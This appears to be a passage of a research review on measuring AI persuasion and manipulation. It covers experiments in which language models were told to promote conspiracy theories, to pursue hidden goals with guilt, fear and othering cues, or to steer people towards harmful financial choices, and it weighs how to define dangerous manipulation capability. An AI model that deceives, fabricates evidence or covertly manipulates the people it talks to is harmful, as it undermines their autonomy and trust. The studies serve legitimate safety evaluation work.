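| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

Claude was better at promoting the theories, Gemini was better at debunking them, and Grok was about equally good at both. The model that made the fewest false claims in this table also raised belief the most, though three models are too few to show a pattern.

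None of the four experiments had a control group that chatted about something neutral, so these figures are simple before-and-after changes. If people's ratings drifted down by 2 points just from being asked twice, Claude would have raised belief by 25.2 points and lowered it by 15.1. The gap between its two groups would be 40.3 points whatever the drift, and it is about 40 points for the other two models too. That gap is the most secure result, and it is very large for a conversation that typically lasted under ten minutes.

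GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which researchers told it to promote one, and refused in another 15.6%. Participants assigned to GPT-5.2 with this instruction believed the theory 14 points less after the conversation than before. OpenAI's safeguards thus led the model to debunk theories it had been told to promote. Compliance also varies with the subject. Kowal and colleagues had found that Claude models almost never argued for extreme topics such as radicalisation, yet Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 97% of the conversations about conspiracy theories.

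### Arguing only with accurate claims

The third experiment tested whether a model could still mislead if it had to be truthful. The researchers took the ordinary GPT-4o, no longer allowed it to invent evidence, and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked as well as before, but persuading people of false claims became much less effective, for two reasons.

In 14.8% of the conversations in which the model was told to promote a theory, it made no real attempt, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points. The model often began by setting out accurate facts and ended up making a case against the theory.

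The other is that its arguments were less effective even when it did try. In those conversations it had 64% of the effect that the same model had without the instruction. The researchers also ran a comparison limited to conversations in which the model was willing to argue for the theory, or would have been if asked. In these, arguing for the theory was about 3 points less effective than debunking it, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The researchers had not registered a plan for this experiment in advance, and they describe its results as exploratory.

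A truthful model could still raise belief in conspiracy theories by choosing which truths to tell. It might point out that the flag on the moon seems to wave in photographs but not mention the rod that held it up. Philosophers and psychologists call misleading people with true statements *paltering*. Most of the model's claims were accurate even when it had permission to lie. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

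How reassuring this is depends on who controls the instructions. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can tell it to be truthful and train it to follow that instruction, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5.2. The chatbot would still be just as good at debunking false beliefs. But a fraudster who had stolen the model's weights would leave the instruction out.

### How far the symmetry goes

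Conspiracy theories are a special case, because people care about them and have often heard the arguments before. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used a more neutral test, a quiz with two possible answers to each question, one of them correct. Some people took the quiz alone. Others had a chat partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person whom the researchers paid for successful persuasion. For each question, the researchers secretly told the partner to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one.

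| Who took part in the chat | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (quiz taken alone) | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans in both directions. It raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it was honest and lowered it by 15.1 when it was deceptive, which makes deception look slightly stronger. But people who took the quiz alone got only about 30% of the questions wrong, so an honest persuader had much less room to make a difference, as Liu, Salvi and colleagues acknowledge. Dividing each change by the room available gives:

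- honest persuasion: 12.2 / 29.8 = 41% of the possible improvement
- deceptive persuasion: 15.1 / 70.2 = 22% of the possible damage

By this measure the truth had a clear advantage. Both calculations are correct, but the 15.1 points measure the total damage, while the percentages show whether it is easier to correct people or to mislead them. A second experiment with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, found a similar pattern, with a gain of 8.3 points and a loss of 17.5.

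People also learned to resist Claude's wrong advice during the quiz. With each question they became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to follow it, while they followed its right advice about as often as before. People who had confidently held on to a correct answer against Claude's arguments then followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. They did not become similarly wary of human persuaders. This learning might therefore weaken a campaign that needs to mislead the same people every week, but not a pension fraud, which has to work only once.

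Several other findings limit the symmetry, most importantly that the people whom models talked into conspiracy theories were undecided to begin with. Debunking has worked on people whose belief averaged about 80 out of 100, but nobody has shown that a model can persuade people who are equally sure that a theory is false. The researchers leave that question to future work.

No one knows how long the induced beliefs would have lasted, either. Sending participants home with a false belief to find out would have been wrong, so the researchers corrected everyone whom a model had tried to persuade of a conspiracy theory. They told each of these participants that the AI might have lied, and then had them talk to a new model that rebutted the false claims one by one. Afterwards, participants typically believed the theory less than they had at the start. A correction can therefore undo the damage,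 but the correcting model had the whole earlier conversation and the instructions to mislead. A real victim's family will seldom have either, and may not learn of the manipulation until much later.

Debunking also produced more very large changes of belief and did more to change what people would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After conversations that promoted the theory, it rose by fewer than 9 points with each model, and none of these rises was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect, which would slow the spread of a false belief but do little for someone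 who acts on it alone.

### A harmful act or a dangerous ability

If the belief-change definition is meant to identify harmful acts, the debunking experiments refute it. It would wrongly classify the conversation that led someone to a better-founded view of the moon landings as harmful.

Debunking is a much weaker objection if the definition is meant to identify dangerous capabilities. The relevant measure is then D(u), the change in belief under the worst instructions a misuser might give. A high score for debunking is evidence that the model would also score high for promoting false beliefs. That inference would have been roughly right for Claude, Gemini and Grok. It would have failed for GPT-5.2 as OpenAI sells it, because the product mostly declined to mislead. Whether it would also fail for a copy of GPT-5.2 without safety training is unknown, because nobody in these studies tried to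 remove that training.

A developer should therefore not rely on debunking scores alone. It should test how well the model argues both for and against false beliefs, using undecided volunteers and correcting any false claims at the end, as the researchers did here. This takes more work and would need an ethics board's approval, but four such experiments have already taken place.

If a developer responds to a model crossing the threshold by making it less persuasive for everybody, the public loses a good way to correct false beliefs. But the capability reading doesn't require that response. In the experiment with GPT-4o, telling the model to be truthful made it worse at misleading people but no worse at correcting their false beliefs. A developer can treat the ability as dangerous and still choose safeguards that preserve its best uses.

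The difference between acts and abilities is easier to see in four invented conversations about a rumour that a measles vaccine is a plot to make people infertile.

| Conversation | Belief-change | Mechanism-based | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate debunking that works.** A chatbot gives a mother good evidence that the rumour is false, and she stops believing it. | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Not dangerous |
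| **False persuasion that works.** A chatbot invents government documents that prove the plot. A father cancels his son's vaccination, and the boy nearly dies of measles. | Dangerous | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| **Guilt and threats that fail.** A chatbot tells a believer that she is a bad mother and threatens to report her to the school unless she drops the rumour. She logs off, unmoved. | Not dangerous | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
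| **Accurate one-sided advocacy that works.** A chatbot gives a voter only the true facts that favour compulsory vaccination, and she comes to support it. | Dangerous | Depends on whether the list of tactics includes cherry-picking | Not dangerous |

The chatbots in the first and third conversations are trying to establish the same true belief, one with evidence and the other by bullying. Under the belief-change definition, using evidence counts as dangerous manipulation and bullying does not, which is wrong in both cases. The mechanism-based definition classifies both correctly. The combined definition also excludes the bullying, because it had no effect. That seems reasonable for a law against serious harm, but less so for a rule about how chatbots should treat people.

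Suppose that one model took part in all four conversations, and a developer wants to know how dangerous it could become if a fraudster used it. The mother who changed her mind and the voter who was won over are both useful evidence that the model can change people's minds. The failed threat is of little help, because one believer resisted one clumsy attempt and a misuser with a stolen copy could try thousands of others. Judging by these conversations, the belief-change definition seems poor for assessing conduct but fairly good for assessing ability.

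### Who decides which beliefs are false

The belief-change definition could be changed to count only movement towards false beliefs. An AI that talks people out of believing the moon landing was faked would then pass, and one that talks them into it would fail. But the developer would need someone to decide which beliefs are false, and a company that does this for its own products will face accusations of bias whatever it decides.

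Some of the theories that participants in these experiments named are hard to judge true or false. One common choice was that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, which some serious people think is plausible. MK-Ultra was a real conspiracy that the CIA kept secret for about two decades, so a tester in 1970 who relied on official sources would have marked down any chatbot that persuaded people it was happening.

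News events are harder still, because at first nobody knows what happened. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studied debunking in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and again after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, 1,514 Americans who held conspiratorial beliefs about one of these events took part. Some talked with a chatbot that examined their reasons, said when there was too little information to draw a conclusion, and pointed them to credible sources.

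That method suggests a more modest standard. A tester needs to know only whether the chatbot's confidence matched the evidence available at the time, not what really happened. Someone still has to assess the evidence, but it is easier to agree that a claim is unproven than that it is false. The assessor may be another AI model. In the experiments on arguing people into conspiracy theories, a model with web access scored the accuracy of more than 127,000 claims. The researchers cite earlier work in which its verdicts tracked those of professional fact-checkers, which is reassuring for research. But a regulator who made a company's right to release a model depend on such scores should expect a challenge.

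Defenders of the mechanism-based definition think a tester can recognise many tactics without knowing who is right. Calling someone a bad mother to change her opinion of a vaccine is a guilt trip whether or not her opinion is correct. Inventing a government document as evidence of a plot is deceptive even if a genuine one later proves the plot was real. The tester still has to check some small facts, such as whether the document exists, but people who disagree about the larger question can usually agree on them.

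This reply is convincing for lies and pressure, but much less so for paltering, which deceives through a selection of true statements. To show that the remark about the waving flag is misleading, a tester has to know about the rod and judge that a fair account would have mentioned it. That is simple for the moon landings. But on a disputed question, such as whether a vaccine should be compulsory, the tester's judgement of which facts a fair account must include will often depend on their own opinion, which again raises the question of who decides.

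A tester who penalises one-sided selection of facts must also apply that rule to debunkers. The model in the 2024 experiments had instructions to change people's minds, and its accurate claims may have left out awkward facts that a neutral expert would have mentioned. Debunkers would probably lose little under a stricter rule, since the model that Costello and colleagues told only to inform people did about as well.

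Under the capability version of the belief-change definition, a developer can score a model without deciding which claims are true. It can recruit undecided people, have the model argue for a claim with half of them and against it with the other half, and measure how far apart the two groups' beliefs end up. The 40-point gap for Claude, Gemini and Grok would be the same whichever side was right. The developer needs a standard of accuracy only later, when it decides what the safeguards should stop the model from saying.

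## Whether manipulative tactics predict changed minds

In the debunking experiments, a model changed many minds mostly by presenting evidence. Whether manipulative tactics help a model change more minds is a separate question. Counting tactics such as guilt trips in transcripts is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of volunteers, and if the count predicted how far beliefs move, developers could use it to estimate belief change. Akbulut and colleagues measured both the tactics and the belief change in the same conversations.

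### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

The researchers ran nine experiments, one for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country. 10,101 people took part, with 3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. The researchers randomly assigned about a third of participants to each of three conditions. In two of them, participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to oppose a policy. In one of these two, called explicit steering, the model was also instructed to use manipulative cues. The third group instead read flip cards that argued for the same goal, for example six short arguments against the policy.

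| Subject | What participants decided | Action without money | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | How far they supported a policy, such as letting police use live facial recognition | Signing a petition | Giving part of their bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one | Asking to see a financial adviser | Investing a small bonus according to their chosen split |
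| Health | Which of two supplements they preferred, for sleep, digestion or inflammation | Asking to see a health adviser | Giving up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement |

Akbulut and colleagues invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements. They recorded each decision on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation or the cards, and counted two kinds of change. A belief *flipped* if the person started on the opposite side from the goal and crossed the midpoint. It *strengthened* if the person started neutral or leaning towards the goal and moved at least half of the remaining distance towards it, for example from 60 to 80.

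The table gives the share of people in each condition who changed their minds or acted, with odds ratios relative to the flip-card condition. The numbers come from a revised version of the paper, which corrected an error in data filtering.

| Subject and outcome | Flip cards | Goal only | Goal and cues | Odds ratio, goal only | Odds ratio, goal and cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39 | 1.46 |
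| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 | 2.10 |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.25 | 1.34 |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53 | 4.76 |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 | 3.44 |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38 | 1.52 |
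| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73 | 1.04 |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 | 1.42 |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02 | 1.16 |

Talking to the model usually changed more minds than reading the cards, except in health. Telling the model to use manipulative cues made much less difference. In the policy conversations, this instruction raised the share of replies containing at least one cue from 8.8% to 30.3%, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two AI conditions. Across all three subjects, the two conditions differed significantly in only three of twelve comparisons: strengthened beliefs in finance, and both kinds of belief change in health. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative cues does not consistently predict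 how many minds the model changes.

### A small effect or none

A real difference can exist even when a result is not statistically significant. In all twelve comparisons, people whose model was instructed to manipulate changed their minds or acted at least as often as the other AI group, and usually a few percentage points more often. The comparisons are not independent, because the same people appear in several of them, but the pattern fits a small effect better than no effect.

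The design would also have struggled to detect a moderate effect of the cues. The cue rates are per reply, so the share of people who met at least one cue depends on how long the conversations were. Suppose that each had five replies and that cues fell among them at random. The share of people who met a cue would be:

- goal and cues: 1 − (1 − 0.303)⁵ = 84%
- goal only: 1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ = 37%

If meeting a cue made an extra 5 people in 100 change sides, the two groups would differ by about 5% of 47 points, or 2.3 points. For flipped policy views, the observed difference was about 3 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way, given a little over 500 people in each group. On these assumptions, the cues could have had no effect, or they could have made nearly 20 extra people in 100 change sides.

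The three significant differences are also hard to interpret. Akbulut and colleagues scored cues only in the policy conversations, where they had validated their scoring, so nobody knows how much more often the finance and health models manipulated when told to. The health results may have little to do with manipulation. Participants there rated the model's knowledge at 2.78 out of 5 when it was given only the goal and 3.32 when it was also told to use cues, and they found it more helpful with the cue instructions. On policy, the two knowledge ratings were almost identical, at 4.32 and 4.36. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model stick closely to its instructions on health, which made it dull to talk to. If so, the extra instructions may have helped by giving it more to say.

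### What the cards do to the odds ratios

The model instructed to manipulate strengthened the beliefs of 49% of eligible people in finance and 59% in health. The odds ratio for strengthened beliefs was still much higher in finance (4.76) than in health (1.04), mainly because the finance cards strengthened only 17% of beliefs, against 58% for the health cards. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the health cards took the form of reviews from a focus group, which people may have found more appealing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

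The cards were already one-sided persuasion, so the odds ratios measure only what the conversation added. No condition had the model try to persuade people with facts alone, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of manipulation from that of a fluent partner who answers questions. This is the most important missing comparison for setting a threshold. Two models with hidden goals changed roughly the same number of minds, but an honest advocate might have changed just as many.

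### Counting the cues

Akbulut and colleagues scored the transcripts for eight cues from El-Sayed and colleagues' list: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, making people doubt their own perception, making them doubt the people and institutions around them, and "othering and maligning", which means setting one group against another and blaming it unfairly. A language model judged whether each reply contained any of these cues. Fear, othering and guilt were the most common.

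On clear examples labeled by professors who study manipulation and related subjects, the judge was accurate 94.8% of the time. On harder cases, built from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human labels only 57.3% of the time, and people rejected about three in ten of the replies it marked as manipulative. The researchers also had experts label a small number of these harder cases and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which accounts for chance. The experts' agreement with the judge was 0.15, and their agreement with ordinary people was −0.046, slightly worse than chance.

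If the judge misses some guilt trips and flags some innocent remarks, the conversations it labels manipulative become more like those it labels clean, which tends to make a real difference in their effects look smaller. The measured link between tactics and changed minds may therefore be weak partly because the judge miscounted the tactics.

The rate also depends on whether the user is a real person. When another model played the user, the judge found manipulative cues in 64.5% of replies under explicit steering and 22.3% when the model was given only the goal, more than twice the rates with real people. Under explicit steering, a developer with a 50% limit would therefore pass the model when it was tested with real people and fail it when it was tested with simulated users. Akbulut and colleagues could also give the model more aggressive instructions with simulated users than was acceptable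 with human participants, so the instructions in the human experiments were probably milder than those a determined fraudster would write.

### Fear and guilt, othering and doubt

In the policy conversations Akbulut and colleagues studied, people were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned a group or made them doubt the people and institutions around them. No cue was significantly associated with signing a petition or donating.

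It would be a mistake to infer that guilt trips backfire, because the researchers did not randomly assign cues. The model chose when to use them, and it may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting:

person resists → model tries guilt → person still does not change their mind

In that case, appeals to guilt would be correlated with failure to persuade even if they helped a little, just as a hospital's strongest drugs are correlated with its sickest patients. The topic could also distort the results, because the model may have found it easier to malign somebody when arguing about gig-work platforms or public broadcasters than about a minimum wage, and beliefs about some policies may be easier to change.

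The correlations may also be due to chance. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, and one or two would look significant at the usual 5% level even if no cue had any effect. Akbulut and colleagues left out rare cues, which lowers the number of correlations. They corrected their comparisons between conditions for multiple testing, but not these correlations. King wrote in Google DeepMind's summary of the research that some tactics "may be more likely to result in harmful outcomes" and that this needed further research. However, the correlations concern beliefs, and the experiments did not measure harm.

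Cues such as appeals to guilt might also make a message less persuasive, because they take up sentences the model could have used for evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims accounted for most of the differences between persuaders. If a cue adds a little pressure but displaces an argument, the net effect could be close to zero.

### Beliefs, actions and countries

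Changes in belief also did not always match willingness to act. In health and policy, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often than British and American participants, but were more willing to commit to an action. Indian participants differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons combined conditions, so they show that people in the three countries responded differently to the tasks, but not that the model manipulated one population more successfully than another.

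Some of the actions are also odd measures of manipulation. If someone asks to see a financial adviser after a chatbot has pushed a risky fund, the adviser may protect them from it. The sums were small too; the finance bonus was £1 or $1. King cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere.

### A hidden goal without a list of tactics

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment with the neutral AI condition that Akbulut and colleagues lacked. In it, 233 people faced hypothetical decisions about money or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an agent that tried to help, an agent that secretly aimed to steer them to a harmful option,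 or an agent with the same secret aim and a set of established psychological strategies.

| Agent | Switched to a harmful option, money | Switched to a harmful option, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for money, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with a hidden aim. The odds ratio between the two agents is 4.0 using the table and 3.0 using the abstract, so the effect is large either way. Part of the effect reflects how useful the neutral agent was, since nearly a third of the people who talked to it about money switched to the best option, compared with about 5% of those who talked to the other agents.

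Harmful choices were no more common with the strategies, which matches the policy results at Google DeepMind, but the sample was too small to rule out an effect. The 233 people were split across two kinds of decision and three agents, which left about 39 per group, each making three decisions. The margin of error on the difference between the two manipulative agents is therefore at least 12 percentage points. With the strategies, people's ratings of the options shifted somewhat more for financial decisions and somewhat less for emotional ones. There was a similar hint in finance in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, where orders to manipulate strengthened more beliefs.

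Manipulative tactics may work less well when people notice them. Among people making financial decisions, 28.9% of those whose agent used manipulative strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose agent had only the hidden aim. This is weak evidence, since the groups amount to about eleven people and five, but a tactic that works on some people and alerts others could easily have no average effect.

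Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. Tactics may still matter, because an agent that chooses its own words can manipulate without being given a list of tactics. The Gemini model that received only a goal still used manipulative cues in 8.8% of its replies. Both experiments compared a model that was free to manipulate with one told how to, and neither included a persuader with the same goal that was forbidden to manipulate.

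### Evidence that some tactics matter

Researchers who control a chatbot's wording more tightly have found that a single technique can have an effect. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to change US defence spending with the help of a neutral chatbot or one of two that framed the choice in terms of particular values. With the content controlled, framing alone significantly changed people's budgets. Some people whose values clashed with the frame became more attached to their original choice. Such backfiring would shrink the average effect, and might help explain why a cue can appear ineffective across a whole sample when it moves people in opposite directions.

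Akbulut and colleagues' eight cues don't include framing or flattery, although El-Sayed and colleagues list both among the features that contribute to persuasion. A developer who counted only the eight cues would therefore have no record of either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI persuaders argued for true or false positions, and the researchers tagged the strategies in each conversation. In one of their analyses, flattery was the only strategy that predicted success, with an odds ratio of 2.49. Like the fear and guilt results, this is a correlation, and persuaders may have flattered people who were already changing their minds.

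Exposing the tactics seems to weaken them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports that people who talked to a manipulative agent shifted by 15.3 points towards its goal, compared with 3.3 points for people who saw the tactics labelled as they occurred. Warning people beforehand hardly reduced the effect of Costello and colleagues' debunking model. Evidence may therefore lose less of its effect than manipulation does when exposed, as we would expect if manipulation is hidden influence. However, a warning at the start is much weaker than labels throughout a conversation, and the labels also revealed that the agent had an agenda. The labelling experiment varied how much people knew about the tactics, so it doesn't show how far the agent would have moved them without any.

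### Consequences for the three definitions

A developer who used the mechanism-based definition, with a limit of 20% of replies containing manipulative tactics, would classify Gemini 3 Pro as dangerous under explicit steering but not when given only the goal, although it changed about as many minds about policy in both cases. That is a serious problem if the developer chose the definition because manipulative tactics are supposed to predict outcome harm. It matters less if the developer is concerned with process harm, because people in the explicit steering group did receive more guilt trips and scaremongering, whatever they ended up believing.

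The belief-change definition, by contrast, can miss differences in tactics. The two conditions have nearly the same D, even though one model manipulated more than three times as often as the other. Liu and colleagues nonetheless write that "a significant opinion shift indicates successful persuasion and manipulation". By that reading, Gemini 3 Pro's 98.8% success rate in one of their tests would make it a highly successful manipulator, even if every argument it gave was honest. Defenders of the belief-change definition can reject this inference without giving up the definition.

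The combined definition is hard to apply because it requires showing that the manipulative tactics caused the change in belief. A developer could measure frequent manipulative cues and large changes in belief even if the cues caused little of the change. Suppose that 60 people in 100 change sides after talking to a model that uses guilt, and 57 would have done so after hearing the same arguments without it. Guilt then accounts for only 3 of the 60. The European Commission asks for a plausible causal link, which a regulator could probably find in a case like this. A developer who wants to know whether removing the guilt trips would make the model safe needs to measure how much of the change they cause.

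Giving the model a plain goal produced nearly all of the effect that explicit orders did, at least on policy. A developer estimating D(u), the change of belief under a misuser's instructions, might therefore not need to search very far for the worst instructions. But Akbulut and colleagues tested only one model, with eight cues and two sets of instructions mild enough for human participants. We can also learn little from their results about how models compare with one another, the comparison a threshold is meant to make. Finding out whether models that use more cues also change more minds would require testing many models.

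### An experiment that would separate tactics from arguments

To measure what a cue contributes, researchers would have to assign it at random and keep everything else the same. They could have a model write two versions of each reply with the same facts and length, only one of which includes a false deadline, and show each person one version at random. The model would no longer choose when to apply pressure, so a person's resistance could not cause the cue to appear.

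*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) describes a similar design. Each of 120 people completed twelve tasks, some with replies that used authority, urgency or the supposed agreement of others, and some with neutral replies of similar meaning. Using the same people for every condition makes the comparison more precise, but someone who notices false urgency in the second task may be on guard for the other ten. The researchers recruited participants through academic mailing lists and professional online communities. The participants' average age was 28.6 and a third had studied computer science, so they were unlike the people pension fraudsters usually target.

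A larger version would need a group that chats about something neutral, a group that hears only accurate arguments, and a separate group for each cue. The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 46% to 51% in the share of people who change sides, researchers need about 1,560 people per group. Testing eight cues against one group that hears the same arguments without a cue would take about 14,000 people, more than Akbulut and colleagues recruited for all nine experiments, and correcting for the number of comparisons would raise that total. A first study could use fewer people by testing fewer cues, such as false urgency and induced doubt.

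The experiment should measure both a rating on a scale and a decision that costs people real money, which the researchers would refund afterwards. Trained people should check the labels on a sample of replies. If the versions with and without a cue were within a point or two of each other on both measures, a developer could treat the rate of that cue as a measure of conduct and stop expecting it to predict effects. If false urgency changed how people spent their money but not their opinions, the developer would have reason to limit that cue in particular and to distrust any threshold based on opinions alone. Repeating the experiment with a weaker and a stronger model would show whether the same guilt trip becomes more effective as models improve.

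## Whether honest argument can be dangerous

An experiment of that kind would show what false urgency or guilt adds to an argument, but not whether the argument is dangerous without them. The mechanism-based definition exempts rational persuasion, so it is a safe basis for a threshold only if persuasion by facts and reasons does no severe harm, which is far from obvious. A recruiter for an armed group could tell a young man only true stories about massacres of his people, and the young man might then kill someone.

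Akbulut and colleagues set this question aside in a footnote as outside the scope of their work, which was reasonable for experiments on manipulation. A developer choosing a threshold can't ignore it, because the largest experiments on political persuasion suggest that models persuade mainly with facts, or with claims that sound like facts.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. People talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 models that argued for a political statement, and the researchers measured how much their agreement with it changed compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The statements covered 707 issues, balanced between left and right.

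The researchers first asked whether larger models persuade better, since only rich companies can build the largest. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 points to the shift in opinion. But two versions of GPT-4o of the same size were 3.5 points apart, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The versions differed only in their post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text.

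The researchers then did their own post-training, using 56,283 earlier conversations to train a model to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the predictor picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching the 2024 version of GPT-4o. *Artificial Influence* had listed this ability to choose among drafts as an advantage of AI persuaders.

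Personalisation mattered much less than many people feared. Giving the model a person's views, age or politics, or training it on such data, never added more than 1 point.

The researchers also randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. The most effective instructions were to concentrate on facts and evidence. They moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to reframe the issue in moral terms did worse than the basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions.

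### More persuasive and less accurate

A model with web access rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But most of what made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

| Change | Shift in opinion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
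| Choosing the reply predicted to persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Training on earlier successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |

David Rand, who worked on the experiments, suspects that when a chatbot is pushed to give more and more facts, it runs out of accurate ones and starts inventing others (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

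Whether the false claims persuaded people matters for the mechanism-based definition, because if they did, a developer could make a model less dangerous by making it honest. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that they did not. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, false claims had no additional persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

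The researchers also estimated that a model with every setting chosen for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points and make 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or about 6.6, would be inaccurate. If each claim adds 0.3 points, removing the inaccurate ones would reduce the shift by about 2 points, to nearly 14. This calculation is crude because the 0.3 comes from a correlation and the true claims may be less convincing without the false ones. Still, it gives little reason to expect that accuracy would make such a model harmless.

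### Voters in three countries

*Nature* published a related study by Lin and colleagues at the same time as *Science* published the work on persuasion's levers. Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two main candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

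The chatbots had instructions to be respectful and rely on facts. In the US, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him according to Waldron, but 2.3 according to a co-author quoted in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

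When the researchers barred the chatbot from using facts, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. The chatbots rarely used anger or social pressure, so a tester checking for a list of manipulative cues would probably have judged most of these conversations acceptable.

The claims were mostly accurate, but in all three countries chatbots supporting the candidate further to the right made more inaccurate ones. An AI model checked the claims, and politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the pattern. Waldron reports that Gordon Pennycook, another of the researchers, linked it to the repeated finding that social media users on the right share more inaccurate information. Argyle (2025) reports in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that false claims persuaded people as well as true ones did in both studies.

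### Selection, volume, mistakes and hidden sponsors

Few of these conversations were clearly rational persuasion or clearly manipulation. Suppose a construction firm pays for a chatbot to win over a town that is about to vote on a bypass. The chatbot doesn't threaten or flatter anyone, but it argues only for the bypass, makes more factual claims than anyone could check, gets some of them wrong and never mentions the firm. A tester has to decide whether each of these four behaviors is a manipulative tactic.

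**One-sided selection.** Rand says that even arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking, so a tester who uses their full list would count it. But omission may not be the main way models slant the truth. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 versions of language models the same six facts about a decision, three favourable and three unfavourable. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution that wanted, say, more people to enrol. When writing for the institution, models omitted almost nothing extra, at most about one more unfavourable fact than favourable fact per ten summaries. They tended instead to put favourable facts earlier and soften the unfavourable ones, as when a charge of up to $8,900 becomes "just $8,900".

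Nearly all these summaries pass if the tester counts only omissions, but if slanted order and wording count too, every model used the tactic more often when it had a goal. *JANUS* did not test human readers, so nobody knows whether the slant would have changed a decision. A test that counted slant would also fail most advertising and every barrister's closing speech.

**Too many claims to check during the conversation.** In the contest with expert debaters, the AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. At two minutes each, checking them would take over an hour. El-Sayed and colleagues count overwhelming someone with technical terms they cannot follow as manipulation, but the AI's claims were in plain language.

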